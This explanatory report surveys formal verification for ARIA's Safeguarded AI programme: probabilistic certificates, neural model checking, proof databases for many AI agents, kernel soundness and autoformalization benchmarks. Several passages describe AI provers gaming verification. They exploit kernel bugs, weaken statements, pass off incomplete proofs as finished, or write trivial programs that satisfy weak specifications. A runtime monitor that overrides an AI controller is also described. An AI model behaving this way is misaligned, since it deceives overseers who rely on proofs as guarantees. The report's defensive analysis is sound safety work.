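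In this case the bound equals the exact risk. A cruder function, V(k) = k/10, passes the same three checks, since it falls by 0.02 on average at each step, but it gives a looser bound of 20%. Failing to prove that a risk is small is therefore weak evidence that it is large.

Suppose engineers know only that the probability of a rise is between 0.40 and 0.45. They can use the worst case, 0.45, which replaces 1.5 in the formula with 0.55/0.45 and gives a bound of about 7.7%. This bound holds for every probability in the range, even if the probability changes from step to step, so the certificate also works with the imprecise probabilities described in the previous section.

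If the true probability is 0.5, however, the risk is 20%, about nine times the original bound. The original proof is correct for the probability it assumed, and a checker given the right probability would have rejected the function. The crude function k/10 would still have given a correct bound, because it works for any probability up to 0.5. A loose certificate can remain correct under modelling errors that invalidate a tight one, which is a reason not to judge certificates only by how small a risk they prove.

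### Requirements about what happens over time

The rule above covers things that must never happen. Engineers also need to state that a delivery eventually arrives, or that a controller answers every request. Linear temporal logic, a standard language for such requirements, adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), the same three researchers introduced the first supermartingale certificates for a class of requirements that includes everything linear temporal logic can express.

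The method starts by translating the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the relevant history of a run. The requirement then becomes one or more pairs of events, A and B, and a run meets it if, for every pair, either A eventually stops happening or B keeps recurring forever. For "every request gets an answer", A could be a step with a request waiting and B a step with none waiting.

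The certificate for a pair is a quantity that can't go below zero. On average, it falls by at least a fixed amount whenever A happens without B, may rise by a limited amount when B happens, and otherwise doesn't rise. A therefore can't keep happening forever unless B keeps happening too. Each pair can have its own certificate, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) explains that the search can treat the pairs separately.

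This first version could only show that a system meets a requirement with probability one. Abate and colleagues extended it to other probabilities by adding the risk rule. One function limits the chance of leaving some region of states, and the gauges show that any run staying in the region meets the requirement. In one of their examples, a gambler starts with 50 coins and in each round wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The requirement is that the gambler never has fewer than 10 coins and eventually stays at 100 or more. Although there are infinitely many possible states, the certificates place the probability of meeting the requirement between 80% and 83%. The upper bound comes from certifying the opposite requirement, and using a larger region lowers it to 81%.

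Abate and colleagues also prove that a suitable region always exists for bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability. To find such a region, their program searches for polynomials of a chosen degree, using a solver to compute the coefficients and, if the user wants a controller, its settings. Higher-degree polynomials give tighter bounds but take more computation, and the team acknowledges that getting arbitrarily close is often impractical. A search that runs out of time may return a trivial answer, such as a probability of at least zero.

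### Training a neural network as a certificate

A neural network can take shapes that a low-degree polynomial can't, and ordinary machine-learning software can train one. This makes it a natural candidate for a certificate. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. A program simulates the system from many random states and records each state together with the one that followed it.
2. Training adjusts the network until it meets the certificate's conditions on all the recorded steps.
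3. A solver looks for any possible step, recorded or not, on which the network breaks a condition.
4. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and trains the network again. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

Step 3 separates this from ordinary machine learning, where a network only has to do well on examples. The loop may never finish, in which case the user learns little about whether the system is safe.

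*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by Safeguarded AI, applied the loop to digital hardware. The designs are deterministic apart from their inputs, so the certificates contain no probabilities. One small example is a controller that fills a buffer with up to seven packets, empties it, and starts again. The specification requires the buffer to be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. Part of the certificate is a countdown, starting from 14, to the next time the buffer is full. If the buffer never became full again, the countdown would have to fall at every clock tick forever, which is impossible.

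The team took ten standard designs, including display controllers, timers and a thermocouple interface, and varied their size to produce 194 tasks. Each tool had five hours per task. The networks were tiny, usually with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. Neural model checking solved 180 tasks. Of the two commercial tools, which the team did not name, one solved 156 and the other solved none. The academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57.

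Those totals don't show an important difference between simple and more demanding specifications. Three of the designs come with both a simple specification, such as "the signal keeps recurring", and more demanding ones, such as "the signal keeps recurring and keeps switching off again". The breakdown below separates these tasks, using Giacobbe and colleagues' detailed results.

| Tool | Demanding specifications (53 tasks) | All other tasks (141) | Total (194) |
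|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 53 | 127 | 180 |
| Better commercial tool | 17 | 139 | 156 |
| nuXmv | 33 | 84 | 117 |
| ABC | 15 | 42 | 57 |

The neural method's lead over the commercial tool therefore comes entirely from the demanding specifications, since the commercial tool solved slightly more of the other tasks. The commercial tool was also much faster on the largest version of some designs. For example, it needed 13 minutes for the biggest thermocouple interface, while the neural method took more than three and a half hours. Still, the neural method solved all 53 tasks on which established tools struggled, which is a strong result for a prototype. The team chose its own benchmark and warns that results may differ on other hardware.

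Ten of the 14 failures were on one design, a VGA display controller, where training got stuck before the network fitted even the recorded steps. A different network layout solved nine of those ten tasks but only 39% of all tasks. Someone still has to choose the layout, and a failed run may not show whether the layout was poor or the design has no certificate.

Certificates can be slow to check. On 97% of the tasks, checking took longer than training. For the biggest thermocouple interface, training took about two minutes and checking took nearly all the remaining time. The checker is also a large piece of software, whereas a few hundred lines can be enough to check a conventional proof. Some solvers can output a record of their steps for a smaller program to check, and Ammann includes such records among the certificates that the toolkit should support. These records would reduce the amount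 of software that people have to trust, but the solver would still need hours to produce them.

### Certifying a learned controller in stages

The hardware designs contained no AI, but in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) certified neural controllers by training each one together with its certificate. The task was to steer a point through a square of nine rooms without touching the walls. At each step, the controller moved the point a short distance and random noise disturbed it.

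The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, which shows that the point will probably reach a target without first entering an unsafe area. Its value is at most 1 at the start and at least some larger number λ in the unsafe area, and it falls on average by a fixed amount at each step until the point reaches the target. The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/λ. The steady fall ensures that the point doesn't wander forever. Otherwise, this is the risk rule with all the numbers multiplied by λ.

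Žikelić and colleagues also proved a better bound. If the point needs at least N steps to reach a wall, the certificate's value has at least N steps on which to fall, and each step lowers the limit on the risk. With typical values for the nine rooms, a certificate with λ = 100 proves a success probability of at least 99.87%, compared with 99% from the older formula.

A single controller for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the program could not certify it. The team then had the program train separate controllers for moving between pairs of rooms, allowing up to four hours for each. Some of these failed, including one on the simplest route, but the program found another route made of three certified stages. In simulations, the point followed this route without touching a wall.

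The guarantees are weak, though, even for a simple problem with two coordinates and exactly known noise. The certified probability of success was 75.1% for one move to a neighbouring room and 57.7% for a move across two rooms. These probabilities multiply along a route, so three stages at 75% would give only about 42%, which few people would accept for a robot near a wall. The true probabilities may be much higher, since each figure is only a proven lower bound.

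### Combining certificates for connected systems

The parts of a power grid run at the same time and disturb each other, unlike stages, which follow one another. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, April 2026) gives a general way to combine Lyapunov functions for connected parts. ARIA funded both researchers, and Myers leads the project on double categorical systems theory.

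In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a certificate that guarantees something about its outputs as long as its inputs stay within certain limits. Engineers then check that the parts' guarantees, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply what every part assumes. If they do, the certificates combine into one for the whole system. This can greatly reduce the number of states to check. Ten parts with 1,000 states each have 10,000 states in total when checked separately, while the combined system has 10³⁰.

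Lyapunov functions also need a calculation of how strongly the parts disturb each other. Suppose two controllers have errors E₁ and E₂, and each error, left alone, falls at a rate equal to its size. The first controller feeds the second and pushes E₂ up at a rate of at most half of E₁. The sum E₁ + E₂ still falls at a rate of at least half its size, because E₁ falls at least twice as fast as it pushes E₂ up. The sum is therefore a Lyapunov function for the pair.

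If the push were twice E₁, the plain sum would fail, but E₁ + E₂/4 would work. In a loop where each controller's upward push on the other's error is twice its own error, no choice of weights works, and the errors can grow without limit. Capucci and Myers track this effect with a quantity they call slack, which adds up as engineers connect more parts. The combined function proves stability only if some decay remains after subtracting the slack.

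A certificate for a simple model also provably carries over to any detailed model that the simple one faithfully summarises. Safety proofs can therefore directly use the simple stand-ins described in the previous section.

The result is still theoretical. Capucci and Myers leave software for it to future work. They also leave the extension to supermartingales, which engineers would need to combine limits on risk. The result also depends on someone finding good assumptions for each part. If the assumptions are too strict, the other parts can't guarantee them, and if they are too weak, the part may have no certificate.

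### What keeps the systems small

None of these systems is large. The biggest, the hardware tasks, are single modules of a chip. Žikelić and colleagues' system is a point with two coordinates, and Abate and colleagues' example is a gambler whose state is a single number.

Checking a certificate is usually the main obstacle. A common method for continuous states is to divide them into small cells and show that the certificate's conditions hold throughout each cell. With 100 divisions per coordinate, two coordinates give 10,000 cells. A drone with three coordinates for position and three for velocity gives a trillion. More efficient checkers use large cells where the certificate function changes slowly, but the number of cells still tends to grow steeply with each new coordinate. Digital hardware has a similar problem because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states.

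Larger neural networks are also harder to verify, because a solver has to account for every neuron in the certificate, and in the controller if that is also a network. Giacobbe and colleagues' usual certificate had 13 hidden neurons, and enlarging the two layers to 15 and eight made the method slower on almost all the tasks that it still solved. A large language model has billions of parameters. Nobody has a list of the possible states of its surroundings or the probabilities of moving between them, so even a much faster solver would have nothing precise to check. Composition could help with engineered systems made of many small parts, but a language model doesn't divide up in any obvious way.

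### Uses that need no proof about an AI system

Hardware checking is the most mature of these uses. Faults in a finished chip are permanent, and according to Giacobbe and colleagues, verification takes 40% of the time in the median project for reprogrammable chips and 60% for custom ones. The model is the design itself, so nobody has to estimate how likely a counter is to go up. That leaves far less room for the kind of error that made the tank's risk 20% instead of 2.2%, though a factory can still build the chip wrongly.

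A certificate can also be useful while a system runs. Suppose an AI system controls the tank and can raise or lower the level by one unit per step. A simple backup controller produces the original behaviour, in which the level rises with probability 0.4. A monitor watches the level and permanently switches to the backup when it reaches 4. The probability of an overflow is then at most V(4), or about 7.2%, whatever the AI system does. Control engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. The proof covers only the backup, which can be simple enough to certify, but people must also trust the sensor and the switch.

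The switch needs to be permanent because, if operators return control to the AI system each time the level has come down, each new emergency brings another risk of up to 7.2%. After ten emergencies, the limit on the total risk is about 52%. Switching earlier, at level 3, reduces the risk per emergency to 4.2% but interrupts the AI system more often. Operators can use the certificate to quantify this trade-off.

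Monitors can also test the model behind a certificate. Ammann lists this as an aim for the toolkit, with software that would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and alert people when the two don't match. In 1,000 steps under the backup controller, the level should rise about 400 times, give or take about 15. If it rises 500 times, the model is almost certainly wrong, and so is the 2.2%. But a run that starts at level 2 lasts only about nine steps on average, so a monitor would need records from many runs to detect the error, and by then some tanks might already have overflowed.

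## Storing and checking proofs for many AI agents

A model, its specification and its certificates have to stay consistent while people and AI agents change them. If an engineer corrects the probability in the tank model from 0.4 to 0.5, the certificate for a 2.2% risk stops being valid, and so does anything that relied on it. Proof engineers mostly manage such changes with text files and with proof assistants designed for human authors. The infrastructure strand of ARIA's programme is instead meant to give AI agents a database that they can search, change and check in parallel.

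### Why many agents overload a proof assistant

A Lean or Rocq project is a collection of text files in which later files import definitions and theorems from earlier ones. When someone edits a file, the proof assistant reads the text, works out the details that the author left implicit, and passes the resulting proofs to the kernel to check. It then usually has to rebuild every file that depends on the edited one, since a changed definition can invalidate a proof in any of them.

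A single author can tolerate this. But suppose 100 agents share a library and each finishes a change every ten minutes, for a total of 600 an hour. If checking a change against the latest version takes one minute, and the project checks changes one at a time, it can accept only 60 an hour. It could just keep up by checking changes in batches of ten. However, if one change in twenty is faulty, about 40% of these batches fail, and the project must run more checks to find the faulty changes.

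Large text files also cause trouble for the language models that write the proofs. The main library of Metamath, a proof system with very simple rules, is a single 48 MB file. Yuan (2026) reports in *Introducing ProofScaffold* that feeding this file to a model often leads to invented imports and unfocused proof searches, so Yuan's team built a package manager for Metamath proofs. Checking the library is fast, though. Mario Carneiro reported in *Metamath Zero* (2019) that his checker verified the whole library, as it then stood, in less than 200 milliseconds.

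Existing tools can support a large group when the work divides into independent parts. *The Equational Theories Project* (Tao, 2025) describes a collaboration that combined many contributors, AI assistance and machine-checked proofs. The contributors set out to determine, for every pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether one implies the other. Each could answer some of the roughly 22 million questions without affecting anyone else's answers. Agents that build a model of a power grid have a harder time, because they keep changing definitions that other agents use.

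### Structured objects instead of text

In Ammann's design, the database stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects. It would store x + 2 as an addition with two parts, a link to the definition of x and the number 2. Renaming x then changes one label, whereas in a text file it changes every line that mentions x. An agent could also look up which theorems depend on a definition without reading any files.

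Structure should make it easier to combine work. Software engineers usually work on separate versions of a project, called branches, and merge them with git, which compares lines of text. Git often reports a conflict when two people add unrelated functions in the same place. Ataraxy Labs, which develops a merging tool that compares whole functions instead, claims that most conflicts between AI agents are harmless ones like this. The company has an interest in making that claim, but such conflicts do occur.

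Git can also fail in the opposite way, by merging changes that don't fit together. Ink & Switch, a research lab in ARIA's programme that also works on version control for games, gives an example in *Introducing GAIOS* (2025). A game's scene files are text, so git can track them, but it ignores the relationships between their parts when it merges changes, and can leave a project that won't open.

Ammann also wants the database to keep failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that one agent can see that another has already tried a line of proof and got stuck.

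### Merging two reservations

A structured merge can still produce a version that breaks the specification. Suppose a power network has 8 units of free capacity, and the specification limits total reservations to that amount. Two agents start from the same record, with no reservations, and work on separate branches. One reserves 5 units for a factory, and the other reserves 5 units for a hospital. Each branch includes a valid proof that it respects the limit, because 5 ≤ 8. But the merged version contains both reservations, which total 10 units and exceed the limit.

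If the two reservations are on separate lines, a text merge accepts both, and the total is 10. Both proofs are correct, but each covers a list with one reservation, and the merged list has two.

In Ammann's design, the database accepts a merge only if it satisfies the specification. The database would combine the lists and require a proof that 5 + 5 ≤ 8. No such proof exists, so it would refuse the merge and report which limit the agents had broken. It could also list the two reservations and the excess of 2 units. The hospital might then keep its 5 units and the factory reduce its reservation to 3. The database can't make that choice itself, because the specification doesn't define whose reservation should be reduced.

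Careful software teams already have a slower version of this. Their merge queue builds and tests the combined version before it becomes the official one, and the build fails if a proof no longer works. Ammann's design mainly adds speed and a clearer error message. A failed build may only show which line of a proof stopped working, so an agent still has to work out that the cause is a shortage of capacity.

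The speed comes from checking only what a change affects. If the limit is 8 and the database already contains a proof that reservations total 5, a new reservation needs only a proof that it is at most 3. Replacing one valid proof of a theorem with another affects nothing else, since other proofs rely only on the theorem's statement. But lowering the limit to 4 would require rechecking every result that mentions it.

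Each agent would also have its own copy of the database, so that it never has to wait for the network. Automerge, an open-source library that Ink & Switch maintains, already does this for documents. People can edit offline, and their copies converge on the same content once everyone reconnects. But that content can still be invalid. In the example, both copies could converge on a record with 10 reserved units.

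An agent that is out of contact can't check whether another agent has just used the remaining capacity. One solution is to treat its reservation as provisional until a shared version accepts it, which brings back some of the waiting. Another is to give each agent an allowance of 4 units in advance. Any reservations within the allowances are safe together, but neither agent can then reserve 5, even if the other needs nothing. Some requirements don't have this problem. For example, if every reservation on both branches names an owner, so does every reservation in the merged list. How much agents gain from local copies therefore depends on how many of their requirements are of this kind.

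### Checking proofs in parallel

Proofs are well suited to parallel checking. If theorem C uses theorems A and B, one processor can check C assuming A and B are true, while two others check A and B. The database accepts all three once every check succeeds, provided the theorems don't depend on one another in a circle.

Checking a thousand proofs at a minute each takes almost 17 hours on one processor and one minute on a thousand. However, if one of the proofs takes half an hour, the whole job takes at least half an hour, unless the check of that proof can itself be split across processors.

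Wilson (2026), of the software organisation Hellas AI, describes a checker in *Metacat* that might eventually do this. Metacat represents a proof as a diagram in which boxes stand for rules of logic and wires carry formulas between them. For example, one rule derives B from the two formulas "A" and "A implies B". Its box tests whether the second formula is an implication whose first half matches the first formula, and if so outputs the implication's second half. Otherwise, the box outputs nothing and the check fails. A proof is valid if the formulas pass through the whole diagram and produce the claimed conclusion.

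Boxes that don't depend on each other could run at the same time, but the current program runs them in sequence. Wilson hopes for automatic parallel checking and gives no timings.

Metacat stores its diagrams with Hellas AI's *open hypergraphs*, a released library designed for parallel processing. With enough processors, the algorithms behind it can join diagrams in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of their size, so doubling a diagram adds only a fixed amount of time. Graphics processors suit this work because they perform thousands of simple operations at once. Checking may not speed up as much, because a long argument in which each step depends on the previous one still has to run in order.

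### What the projects have released

ARIA's February 2025 call offered £14.2m to between three and six teams for work on infrastructure and interaction. The infrastructure projects were to start in June 2025 and run for 27 months, so a database finished in 2026 would have been ahead of schedule. After the first year, ARIA planned to decide whether each project should continue, based on how well the teams had worked out the theory researchers' requirements.

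ARIA's project list of June 2026 includes only the theory teams, so it is hard to match all the relevant software to ARIA's grants. One of these teams, led by Alexandra Silva, works on automated reasoning for distributed systems that involve chance. Its methods might later help agents find proofs, but its project isn't to build the database.

Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a platform on which the programme's teams can connect their modelling tools. It uses Automerge for version control. By November 2025 its developers had added access control through a system called Keyhive. They were still working on encryption and on preventing people who had lost access from submitting backdated changes.

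The published measurements are about storage. Automerge keeps the full history of each document, which in earlier versions could take up gigabytes of memory. Automerge 3.0, released in July 2025, cut memory use by more than a factor of ten. In November 2025, Ink & Switch reported that its synchronisation servers still sometimes timed out under heavy load. Its remedy, Subduction, divides documents into chunks and sends only what the other copy lacks. By July 2026, Automerge (2026) was preparing Subduction for users who load "low thousands" of documents at a time. Fleets of agents could easily need more, particularly if every theorem is a separate object.

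CatColab, the modelling application, also depends on Automerge. The January 2026 version made Automerge documents the master copy of each model, after Topos Institute found that its previous storage couldn't support formatted text properly. Developers merged 96 sets of changes, including new analyses, into the next version, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026). HASH says that its recently released database tools, which include a store for linked data and a preview of a query language, closely match Ammann's list of requirements. This is the company's own assessment, and a database that checks types of data still does much less than one that checks proofs.

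| Part of the design | Available software | What remains a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Structured objects | Hellas AI's diagram library; HASH's data store | One format for models, specifications and proofs |
| Branches and merges | Automerge, which CatColab uses | Merges that name the broken requirement |
| Writes that need a proof | Metacat, which checks proofs from a command line | A shared database that refuses unproved changes |
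| Parallel checking | Parallel operations on diagrams | Parallel checking of the proofs themselves |
| Local copies | Automerge | Local copies for large fleets of agents |

The two goals in the middle of the table, merges that report which requirement was broken and writes that require a proof, are the most distinctive parts of the design but have the fewest results so far. Ink & Switch says in *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, on the funding platform Manifund, that the programme as a whole will probably miss some of its goals, but that the lab can still deliver useful open-source components.

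### When the kernel is wrong

A database that accepts only proved statements is as reliable as the kernel that checks them. A single soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false, can make every guarantee worthless. If the kernel accepted a proof of 0 = 1, an agent could multiply both sides by 10 to get 0 = 10. The two reservations of 5 units would then total 0, and the database would accept them.

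Soundness bugs in proof checkers are rare, but they do occur. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that, on average, one critical bug had been found in Coq (now Rocq) every year. Its kernel has to handle a complex logic quickly, and the code that makes it fast is easy to get subtly wrong. These bugs have mattered less in practice than their frequency suggests, because triggering one usually takes a strange construction that an honest author has no reason to write.

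AI-driven search weakens that defence. If an agent has to prove that a faulty program is correct, no valid proof exists, so it can succeed only by exploiting a bug in the proof software, weakening the statement or adding a false assumption. Developers who use the kernel's result as a training signal would then reward the exploit. Something similar happened in 2025, when users found that an AI prover had presented some incomplete proofs as finished because an old version of Lean hadn't reported the gaps. The fault was in the software around the kernel. ARIA's cybersecurity call covers hardening the whole proof stack.

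One remedy is a smaller kernel. Metacat's kernel only substitutes formulas into rules, and users supply the rules of logic as data. That leaves little code to trust, but a wrong rule does as much damage as a bug, so people have to examine the rules too. In its call, however, ARIA also asks for a database that can check several kinds of evidence, including Lean proofs, records from automatic solvers and neural certificates. This could mean more code to trust, because each kind may need its own checker, and a bug in any checker could let a false statement into the shared database. Recording which checker accepted each statement would at least limit the damage when someone finds a bug.

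Adding a second checker by a different author probably gives the most protection for the effort. A proof that exploits a programming error in one checker will usually fail in the other, unless both contain the same error, for instance because one author copied a shortcut from the other. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker for Lean written in Lean, could verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and took 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

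Researchers can also prove that a kernel follows the rules of its logic. Sozeau and colleagues did this for a checker that covers a large part of Coq's logic. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light that is proved correct down to the machine code. These proofs must still assume that the logic itself is free of contradictions, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

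The easiest remedy is to audit the axioms, the statements that a proof assistant accepts without proof. In Lean, an author can skip a step by writing the placeholder "sorry". Lean then gives a warning and records the gap as an axiom. A separate command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) is an example of a thorough audit. A GPU kernel is a program for a graphics processor and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. The project used 34,034 lines of proof to verify programs totalling 454 instructions, or about 75 lines per instruction. The audit found no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms.

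A theorem might say that a program gives the right result whenever certain conditions hold. If the conditions can never hold, the theorem is true but useless. The researchers therefore also proved, for every version of each program, that at least one concrete run meets the conditions.

Even this audit can't show that the project describes the processor correctly. The description is 2,629 lines of definitions, including the rules for how memory behaves. Lean doesn't list these rules as axioms, because formally they are definitions. Somebody has to read the definitions and compare them with the real hardware.

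### Who would benefit

Proof engineers can already run an axiom audit and a second checker without anything from ARIA's programme. For a small team, git and a merge queue deal with most of the problems the new database is meant to solve. Moving to the database would mean giving up familiar editors and review tools, or waiting for someone to adapt them. But ARIA asked for a connection to Lean, which could let engineers try the database without abandoning their existing libraries.

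The design makes more sense for a team that runs hundreds of agents on one shared model, with limits that apply to the whole model. The most useful evidence for such a team would be a direct comparison in which the same agents work on the same library, first with a merge queue and then with the new database. If the database doesn't clearly increase the number of correct changes the agents complete per hour, it isn't worth the added complexity.

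Adopters would also need to know who will maintain the software after the programme ends in 2027. ARIA requires permissive open-source licences, so anyone may take it over, but Ammann lists long-term maintenance as an open question. Automerge is more likely to be maintained than the more specialised tools, because developers of ordinary collaborative software have their own reasons to keep it going.

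## Turning informal requirements into formal specifications

A database of checked proofs can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone wanted. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, and even a perfect kernel would accept the trivial proof.

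The engineer can repair the specification by requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input. But if "the same elements" only means that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which would be a serious fault if the numbers were payments. The specification must therefore require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Together with the rule about order, this leaves exactly one correct output for every input.

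As proofs become easier to produce, wrong specifications account for a larger share of the remaining faults. Suppose 5% of a team's programs violate their specifications, and another 5% meet specifications that are themselves wrong. Proving that every program meets its specification would remove the first group, and wrong specifications would go from causing half the faults to causing all of them. Automated search can also make the second group larger. If a specification says only that the output must be sorted, a human programmer uses common sense to infer that it must also contain the same elements as the input. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may instead write a program that always returns an empty list, because that is the easiest program to prove correct.

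A specification that is too strict usually causes less trouble than one that is too weak, because the proof fails and somebody investigates. Overly strict conditions on the inputs are an exception, since the proof can succeed without covering every input that matters. If a sorting specification applies only to lists without repeated numbers, for example, the proof doesn't cover a list of payments in which two amounts are the same.

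### From a sentence to a formal statement

Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal text into formal statements, typically works as a loop:

1. A person supplies the text, often with the formal definitions that it relies on.
2. A language model drafts a formal statement.
3. A proof assistant or verifier type-checks the draft. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
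4. A person or a program tests whether the draft means the same as the text.

Type checking is like checking the units in a physics calculation, which catches someone adding metres to seconds but not someone using the wrong distance. For example, a model might translate "if a − b = 0, then a = b" into Lean and declare a and b to be natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards. The translation passes the type check but is false, even though the original sentence is true of ordinary numbers. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 although 3 and 5 are different. A bad translation can also make a hard theorem easy to prove, for instance by adding assumptions that can never all hold.

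### How researchers measure faithfulness

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal text means. One way to test this is to check whether a prover can derive the statement from an expert's reference statement, and vice versa. For mathematical theorems, the derivations have to be restricted, because any two provable theorems imply each other and "2 + 2 = 4" would otherwise pass as a translation of Pythagoras's theorem. Evaluators therefore allow only short, simple derivations, but this also rejects some correct translations. Program specifications mostly avoid this problem because they are true of some inputs and outputs and false of others, but their reference statements take experts a lot of work to write.

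One way to check a formal statement without an expert reference is to translate it back into English and have a person or another model compare the result with the original text. However, the translation can hide the error it is meant to reveal. For example, "If a − b = 0, then a = b" reads the same in English whether or not subtraction stops at zero.

Researchers can also test a specification on concrete cases, some that it should accept and some that it should reject. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns the first position where it occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if it doesn't occur. With the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the two kinds of case expose different mistakes in the specification.

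| Test case | Correct verdict | A faulty specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself, as an input | Accept | Requires each number to be larger than the last |
| An unsorted list, 3, 2, 3, as an input | Reject | Checks only the length of the list |
| Output −1 when searching for 24 | Accept | Allows only positions within the list |
| Output 3 when searching for 20 | Reject | Allows any position that holds a 20 |

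Cases to reject are harder to collect, because test suites mostly record correct behaviour. Researchers can create them by breaking correct programs or altering correct outputs, and count how many of the faulty versions a specification rejects. For example, the correct sorted output for the input [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3], which can be altered to [1, 3, 2], [1, 2] or the empty list. The engineer's original specification rejects only the first of these, while the repaired one rejects all three. The score depends heavily on which alterations are chosen, since the original specification would have rejected every altered output if they had all been lists in the wrong order.

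Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a real case of almost the same fault. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, without repeats, but did not require every common element to appear in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated check on altered outputs showed that the empty list always satisfied it. Across the full set of specifications, the automated checks found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that the reviewers had missed.

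Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it rejects all wrong behaviour and "complete" if it accepts all correct behaviour, but Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

### Results in mathematics

Large language models made autoformalization practical in 2022. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues showed a model a few examples of translated mathematics, and it perfectly translated 38 of 150 competition problems (25.3%) into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. The team also trained a prover on automatically translated statements, which raised its success rate on the standard benchmark miniF2F from 29.6% to 35.2%.

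Training provers is still a major use of autoformalization. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that Lean provers have learned successfully from autoformalized theorems. Faithfulness matters less here than elsewhere, because a mistranslated theorem can still be a useful exercise. *ATLAS* describes a pipeline for producing verified programs in the language Dafny. The pipeline starts from a description, test cases and a working program in a language such as Python, and has to generate not only a specification but also a new implementation and proof annotations.

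Translation scores in mathematics depend heavily on who or what marks them. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) followed problems from English to a formal proof. Published results of 97% for translation and 69% for proving suggest a combined success rate of about 67%, but the best combination of translator and prover solved about 36%. A considerable part of the shortfall arose because the formal and English versions of more than half the benchmark's problems didn't match. Scores are also lower when a translation must be proved equivalent to a reference statement. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), for example, reports 40.5% on one set of problems for a model trained specifically for translation. Newer models have probably improved on these figures, but a high score is hard to interpret if the reference statements are wrong.

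### Results in software

Agarwal and colleagues built the most informative test so far of how well AI writes software specifications. They asked AI agents to write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Verus is a tool that verifies Rust programs. Each agent had 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem, and could run the verifier and try a few sample cases before submitting.

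Verus specifications are logical formulas, which a computer can't normally run. The team extended Verus to turn them into runnable checks, then tested each specification on an average of more than 200 cases. Many of the cases that a specification should reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. A good specification had to reject both the hacks that broke the problem's rules for inputs and the wrong outputs that other hacks drew from contestants' programs.

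| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The percentages are shares of the 581 problems. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every correct example also accepted an incorrect one, which an evaluation using only correct examples would have missed. Many of the three lowest-scoring models' failures were specifications that didn't compile.

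The difficulty of the programming problems explains few of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and every input had a single correct answer. The model solved 153 of them in Python. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong. AI review is therefore a weak safeguard, at least when the same model does the reviewing.

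The 77.8% figure dates from spring 2026 and is probably too optimistic for ordinary software, because contest problems state the permitted inputs and required outputs unusually clearly and the team had already set the data types. Passing a finite set of tests also doesn't prove that a specification is faithful.

Results are lower for TLA+, a language for systems in which many processes run at once. AI4FM, a research group at Loyola University Chicago, tested 30 models on 205 specifications. At best, 26.6% of the models' specifications were syntactically correct and 8.6% had the right meaning. A TLA+ specification has to describe every order in which events can happen, while a contest problem usually concerns one input and one output.

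### When the request is incomplete

Most requests for software are incomplete, so they don't determine a single formal specification. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. Both readings are reasonable, so even a skilled translator can't tell from the request alone which one the user meant.

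Lahiri uses "intent formalization" for the broader task of turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. Unlike autoformalization, which tries to be faithful to a complete text, it can be limited to the points that people are most likely to misunderstand. The specifications that take the least effort are individual tests. Next come assertions that a program checks while it runs, then logical formulas that a verifier proves for all inputs, and finally specialised languages in which the specification is complete enough for software to generate the program from it.

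TiCoder, a lightweight system from Lahiri's group, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user about those inputs. If the request is for the elements shared by two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no makes clear that the result shouldn't contain repeats, so TiCoder discards the programs that would produce them.

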